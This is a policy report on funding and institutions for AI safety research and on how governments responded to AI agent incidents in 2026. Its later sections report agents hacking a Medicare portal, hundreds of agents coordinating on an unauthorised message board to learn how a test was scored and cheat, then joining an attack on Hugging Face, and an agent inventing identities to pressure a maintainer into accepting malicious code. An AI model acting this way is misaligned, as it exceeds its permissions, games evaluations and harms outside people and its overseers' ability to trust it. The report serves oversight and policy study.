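Researchers who won't change jobs may still give a government part of their time. After the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, Bengio agreed to lead a regular review of the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. The secretariat for the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came from Britain's institute and from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The reviewers included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Zhipu. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, published in February 2026.

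Governments nominate advisers to the project, but the writers decide what to publish. Unlike the IPCC, they don't need officials to approve a summary line by line, so they can produce a new edition in about a year. The drawback is that no government has agreed to the findings. The writers also run no tests of their own and can assess only what companies and other researchers have made public.

An advisory report can't make a government act, either. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* covers a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa about the second edition. One policy adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen".

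The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and voted 117 to 2 the following February to appoint its 40 members, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years as individuals, and no more than two can come from the same country. Each year they must summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. The first summary was due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

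The UN panel gives poorer countries a formal part in the assessment, but it can't cover military AI, and the United States, which has most of the leading developers, voted against appointing its members. With two panels, the same busy experts may also be asked to review much the same research twice.

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a more modest project that would pay about 14 resident scholars to develop new concepts for governing AI, at a cost of $12 million a year. Its model is the early RAND Corporation, where researchers worked out ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Those ideas later gave rival governments a common language for arms control. The project would be cheap, and a position with time to think might attract good scholars. But the nuclear work took about fifteen years, and RAND's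 analysts believed in a missile gap that didn't exist.

### Verification research and prizes

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" AI development. If countries or companies agreed to limit the pace of development, each would want proof that the others were complying. The Institute for Progress found that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology to provide that proof.

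Researchers are studying several ways to check whether AI developers are keeping to an agreement. Meters in a data centre could record power use and other signals that suggest whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Special hardware in the chips could confirm how their owner uses them. A trusted AI could inspect secret files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of a data centre's reported jobs to check that the results match.

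Suppose a company misreports a fraction *f* of its jobs and inspectors rerun *n* of them. If a rerun always exposes a false report, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of the reports are false, 300 checks would catch the company about 95% of the time, provided inspectors know about all the jobs. A company with a secret data centre could pass every check, so the other methods matter too.

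The institute wants an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by the US testing centre and industry. Researchers would stay with their universities, companies and non-profits, and the consortium would give them grants and hardware. Hardware is a serious obstacle for outsiders because one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good test cluster tens of millions. Companies and charities would supply much of the equipment and money. The government would help decide what to check under an international agreement. The institute also wants the Pentagon's DARPA and the National Science Foundation to start their own programmes. In Britain, the Alignment Project and ARIA already spread public money across many groups.

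Some verification problems are clear enough for prizes. A funder could publish recordings of power use, for example, and pay whoever best identifies what the chips were doing. For harder problems, the institute proposes a grand challenge in which a few teams get research budgets and hardware and must defend their designs against attack. US law already lets federal agencies run prize competitions with private money.

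DARPA's experience with prizes is encouraging. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best car drove just over seven. In 2005 DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished. Several of the people involved later helped build the self-driving car industry. DARPA has since run a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, and the winning team received $4 million in 2025.

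Prizes suit tasks like these because anyone can see whether a car has finished the course. They would work badly for alignment in general, because a model might pass the test by cheating. A simple prize also leaves researchers to pay their own costs until they win, so it favours people who already have money and computers.

Some "challenges" work more like grants than prizes. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a Frontier AI Grand Challenge for one project to train a large European model. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won in June with its plan for a model in all 24 official EU languages. Because the winner was chosen before anyone had built the model, the Commission bears much the same risk as it would with an ordinary grant.

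### Rewriting Vannevar Bush's settlement

Grants and contracts of this kind go back to the peacetime system that Vannevar Bush proposed in July 1945. He wanted a national foundation to pay universities for basic research, give them stable funds over several years and leave them to run their own affairs. He asked for $33.5 million in the first year, rising to $122.5 million in the fifth. Senator Kilgore wanted the foundation to answer to elected officials, and in 1947 President Truman vetoed a version run largely by scientists. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950.

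The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American think tank concerned with competition between the United States and China. Its *A New Endless Frontier* (2026) argues that the premise of Bush's system no longer holds. It describes that system as one in which the government pays, universities make discoveries and industry applies them. Now industry has the most advanced tools, and AI is changing how people make discoveries. SCSP has also called for NIST to become the national hub for AI measurement and standards.

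SCSP's description is largely right for AI safety. A university can win a grant to study deceptive models and still be unable to examine the latest models. A new settlement would therefore have to give researchers access to companies' models and computers as well as money. Parts of the old settlement would still be useful. Much safety research is a public good, so somebody besides the companies has to pay for it, and the stable funding Bush wanted would help keep researchers from returning to their old subjects.

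### Which form suits which problem?

A government could use several of these institutions at once, because AI risk includes several kinds of problem. The matches below between institutions and problems are judgements, since nobody has tested the institutions against one another.

| Form | Problem it suits best | Main weakness | Tried for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing centre | Monitoring | Companies can withhold models | Yes, in Britain and the US, but on a smaller scale than the plans |
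| National laboratory with an outside operator | Open scientific questions | Slow to set up; no right to see unreleased models | Not for AI safety; common in other fields |
| Shared international laboratory | Open scientific questions that need costly computers | Members may keep their most valuable work | Just beginning: LawZero has funding, and a European laboratory is due in 2027 |
| International expert panel | Building agreement | Can't test models or make governments act | Yes, two |
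| Small institute of scholars | Building agreement, by developing shared concepts | May take many years | Only proposed |
| Grants and contracts for many groups | Open scientific questions | Researchers may leave when the money ends | Yes, including the Alignment Project and ARIA |
| Prizes | Known engineering tasks with a clear test | Entrants often bear the cost | Yes for software security; only proposed for verification |
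| Verification consortium | Known engineering tasks, in support of agreements | Needs help from the companies it would check | Only proposed |
| Centralised crash programme | Known engineering tasks on a very large scale | Could speed up the technology it is meant to make safe | No |

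## Did the AI incidents of 2026 set off a mobilisation?

Most of the institutions proposed for AI had not been built by the summer of 2026, when a series of incidents gave governments a reason to build some of them. By early December, voters and politicians were paying far more attention to AI, but few governments had put new money into research on its dangers, with Britain the main exception.

### Three incidents and a resignation

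The earliest incident was the last to become public. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

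Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. It may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor".

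The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was much larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents taking a hacking test had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were most often trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat without losing marks. According to Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI's terms for the investigation excluded how well its safeguards had worked and how far the intrusion had spread, so the team couldn't independently assess either.

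Later that month, agents in a UK AISI hacking test took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

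On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He had switched to safety research only a week before, and he left two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, unless governments regulated more strictly or the labs slowed down together.

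People more senior than Coxon had resigned with similar warnings and drawn much less attention. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* (2026) lists several, including Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research and wrote in February that the "world is in peril". Coxon probably had more effect because of the timing. The Hugging Face report had come out less than two weeks earlier, and in the week he left, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its models had broken into real systems during tests.

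He also had help from people in AI safety, who advised him before he resigned and quickly spread his statements, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Some supporters of faster AI development see the episode as a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon replies that he decided to leave on his own and only said in public what researchers say in private.

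### How much did the public care?

Many Americans were already worried about AI before these events. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52% of voters in a poll ending on 2 March were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. After Coxon's resignation, the pollster David Shor found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The polls asked different questions, so the 12-point difference doesn't measure a change in opinion.

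Shor's tracking of how much AI matters to voters is better evidence. The importance they gave it rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, according to a post of his that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints. Even then, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found much the same in October. Among registered voters, 44% said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues, compared with 84% for the economy. So a politician could be fairly sure that voters disliked the way AI was going, but also that most of them would vote on other issues.

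Lawmakers' interest rose faster than voters'. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That autumn he went to Washington to see one representative, and about six turned up with questions such as "How much time do we have?" A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, with METR's president among the witnesses. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz was surprised by how much senators of both parties knew about the incidents. One senator asked whether Congress should ban AI systems from building better AI systems.

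### What politicians did

In early October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times, its charter includes considering whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards. The force has 120 days to report, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. Critics doubt that it will lead to much. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), puts staying ahead of China and keeping the economic gains above the public's concerns.

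Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) makes clear that the force was never meant to do research. The force could in principle help speed up the slow hiring of AI experts, because one of its leaders, Scott Kupor, runs the federal personnel office, but this is not among its reported tasks.

Congress was working on AI legislation before the break-ins. Transformer reported on a draft federal AI bill released in June, and Fist and colleagues list an incident-reporting bill from the same month and the FRONTIER Act from July. Later proposals are tougher. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Such a regulator would need far more technical staff than CAISSI has, so any of the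 bills could eventually bring researchers into government. None had become law by 4 December.

Courts and regulators moved sooner. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and the state sued it on 16 November, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. These cases may help researchers indirectly, because a court can order a company to hand over evidence that the company had kept outside the scope of METR's investigation. Australia set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law in 2027.

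### Where the research money went

Britain responded to the incidents with funding, which was the closest any government came to a mobilisation. Its budget on 28 October included the extra £120 million for UK AISI, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. In total, techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments to study AI.

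Much of the British money is for subjects other than the behaviour that caused the alarm. The largest item, £165 million, is for defence against biological threats, which played no part in the summer's incidents. Another £130 million is for finding software vulnerabilities and defending networks. UK AISI could spend some of its £120 million on alignment, but the published plans don't set an amount. In August, UK AISI had thought another round of grants like the Alignment Project's would be unlikely in 2026.

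There were a few smaller exceptions. Canada and Germany promised money to LawZero in September, but they had probably begun talking before the July break-in, because governments seldom agree on sums of that size within a few weeks. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources* reports that the chipmaker will give British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years, partly for projects led by Oxford and University College London. That would ease one of academics' main shortages, but Nvidia is a private company that earns more when AI grows.

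In the United States, which has most of the leading developers, there was little sign of new public money for safety research. CAISI's budget was still about $10 million in November. After the midterm elections that month, Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, still listed proper funding for the centre among the things Congress might try to pass.

Some researchers left AI companies without government help. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August. Robert O'Callahan thought AI was already progressing too fast, so he resigned from a Google team that was designing faster AI chips. Coxon had urged people at the labs to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. But a researcher who quits in protest doesn't necessarily start working on safety, and no government had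 a programme ready for those who wanted to.

### Did a policy window open?

In Kingdon's theory, an alarming event leads to major change only if a solution is ready and the politics are favourable. Britain and the United States are useful to compare because both learned of the same incidents within a few months.

Both governments already had proposals to draw on. In Britain, techUK had asked for more money for UK AISI in its budget submission, and the institute had the staff to use it. In Washington, the Institute for Progress had costed a bigger testing centre, and the administration had itself requested $27 million. The politics differed, though. British ministers wanted a leading role in AI safety and had a budget due in October, while the American president thought the fears were exaggerated and members of Congress were campaigning.

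This fits Kingdon's account, but almost any result would. The next Congress will be a fairer test, because Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, proposals already exist and lawmakers are alarmed. If safety research still gets nothing by the end of 2027, the theory will have explained little.

Five months is also a short time in public budgeting. After the comet impacts on Jupiter, NASA took four years to accept a formal target for finding asteroids.

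Other causes could explain some of what happened:

- Jobs and electricity bills. In April, 56% of voters said AI hurt job creation and 21% said it helped, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), published in March, an analyst expected data centres and workers' protection to be the main AI issues for voters.
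- The elections. Among voters, 54% of those backing Democratic candidates called AI very important, against 34% of those backing Republicans, so Democrats had a good reason to talk about it anyway.
- Better models. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, The Straits Times reported. Britain announced its package two days later.

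These causes explain why AI was already unpopular, and the third probably helps explain why Britain spent so much on network defence. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also includes £10 million a year to study AI's effect on jobs. But fear for jobs grows over months, so it can't easily account for a year's worth of change in a single week. The lawsuits over Hugging Face and the British unit for rogue agents are also hard to imagine without the incidents. Most likely, slowly rising discontent had made the public receptive, and the break-ins and Coxon's resignation then gave politicians something specific to respond to.

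The Medicare breach, the only incident that directly affected a government, hardly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because officials and the public learned of it three months late. Attention seems to have risen most sharply after a resignation, which caused no harm.

### Would it take something worse?

Wiblin thinks so. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted for a bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. He guesses that only another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation would persuade that many Republicans, or change Trump's mind. An agent might interrupt services people use every day or, in the worst case, AI might cause a pandemic.

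He argues that the days and weeks after such an event could matter more than any others in AI policy. The willingness to act might be 10 or 100 times greater than it is now, so some people should be drafting good laws while they have time to think. Research funding may not have to wait for such an event, since Congress could attach it to the annual defence bill or another bill that a president can hardly refuse to sign.

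Laws made in a panic may be bad. Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Wiblin expects something similar. He thinks that after a severe incident the public may want to see AI companies punished, and that the typical legislator in the debate will know less about AI than those involved today. The swine flu campaign of 1976 shows that a government can move too fast even when its experts are sincere and well informed.

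Both sides want people to prepare, but for different purposes. Wiblin wants to slow the race while models are near human level. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, and would prepare mainly so that a government could manage a slowdown well if it had to. A plan drafted in advance can also be the wrong one, and its backers will want to use it whatever the next incident is.

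Others deny that the incidents were warnings of anything new. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, treats the British case as a mismatch between the agents' abilities and how closely they were monitored. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says that talk of imminent rogue-AI attacks often draws more on science fiction than on the technology.

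A good deal of evidence supports the milder version of this view. Anthropic traced its four incidents to tests by one outside partner, which had connected Claude to the internet by mistake while telling it that it was in a simulation. UK AISI admits that it did not monitor its test live, never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs set a task that seemed impossible to solve within the rules.

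These mistakes explain how the agents could reach real targets, but not fully why they attacked them. Some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. When the institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Ordinary security would still have prevented most of the trouble, so a government that took the sceptics' view would hire security engineers. A government worried that the next model will get past good security would need alignment researchers as well.

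### What could be ready before the next one?

The Hugging Face investigation was useful but narrow. METR now wants outside researchers to trace such incidents to their causes, including the training that encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company. The staff would be cheap. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, ten people for three months would cost

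10 × $350,000 × ¼ = $875,000.

Access is harder to get. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained about OpenAI's restrictive terms and suggested a law requiring companies to submit to an investigation when an incident exceeds a set severity. The reader's model was the US board that investigates plane crashes.

Other preparations take longer or cost more:

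| Preparation | What it would require | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A bigger federal testing centre | A vote in Congress, perhaps as part of a bill the president can't easily veto | $84 million a year for the Institute for Progress's full version |
| Secure computers for studying a dangerous or stolen model | A new kind of data centre, begun well before anyone needs it | Part of the $155 million to $275 million set-up cost of "CAISI+" |
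| A reserve of AI experts | Security clearances, conflict-of-interest checks and employers' consent in advance | Mainly vetting and regular exercises |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | A law, which might win votes from both parties | Very little public money |
| A draft research programme | A list of problems, willing laboratories and terms of access to models | A few salaries |

The secure computers are the most urgent of these, because a government can't buy them quickly after a shock, even if it has the money. The Federation of American Scientists makes this point about its own plan, which it wanted the government to start before needing the full capacity. A draft research programme would cost the least, and would have been useful in September to anyone who wanted to leave a lab for public work.

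Fist and colleagues suggest a way for the government to enlist researchers it could never afford to hire. Officials would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is too dangerous. If a company crossed that line, it would get incentives to move people and computers from its riskiest projects to work that makes further automation safer. Anthropic reported using about 6% of its research computing for safety. Doubling that share would add more capacity than most public grants can buy, and the researchers would keep their jobs and access to the latest models. Officials would need enough experts of their own to tell whether the company had changed its research or only relabelled it.
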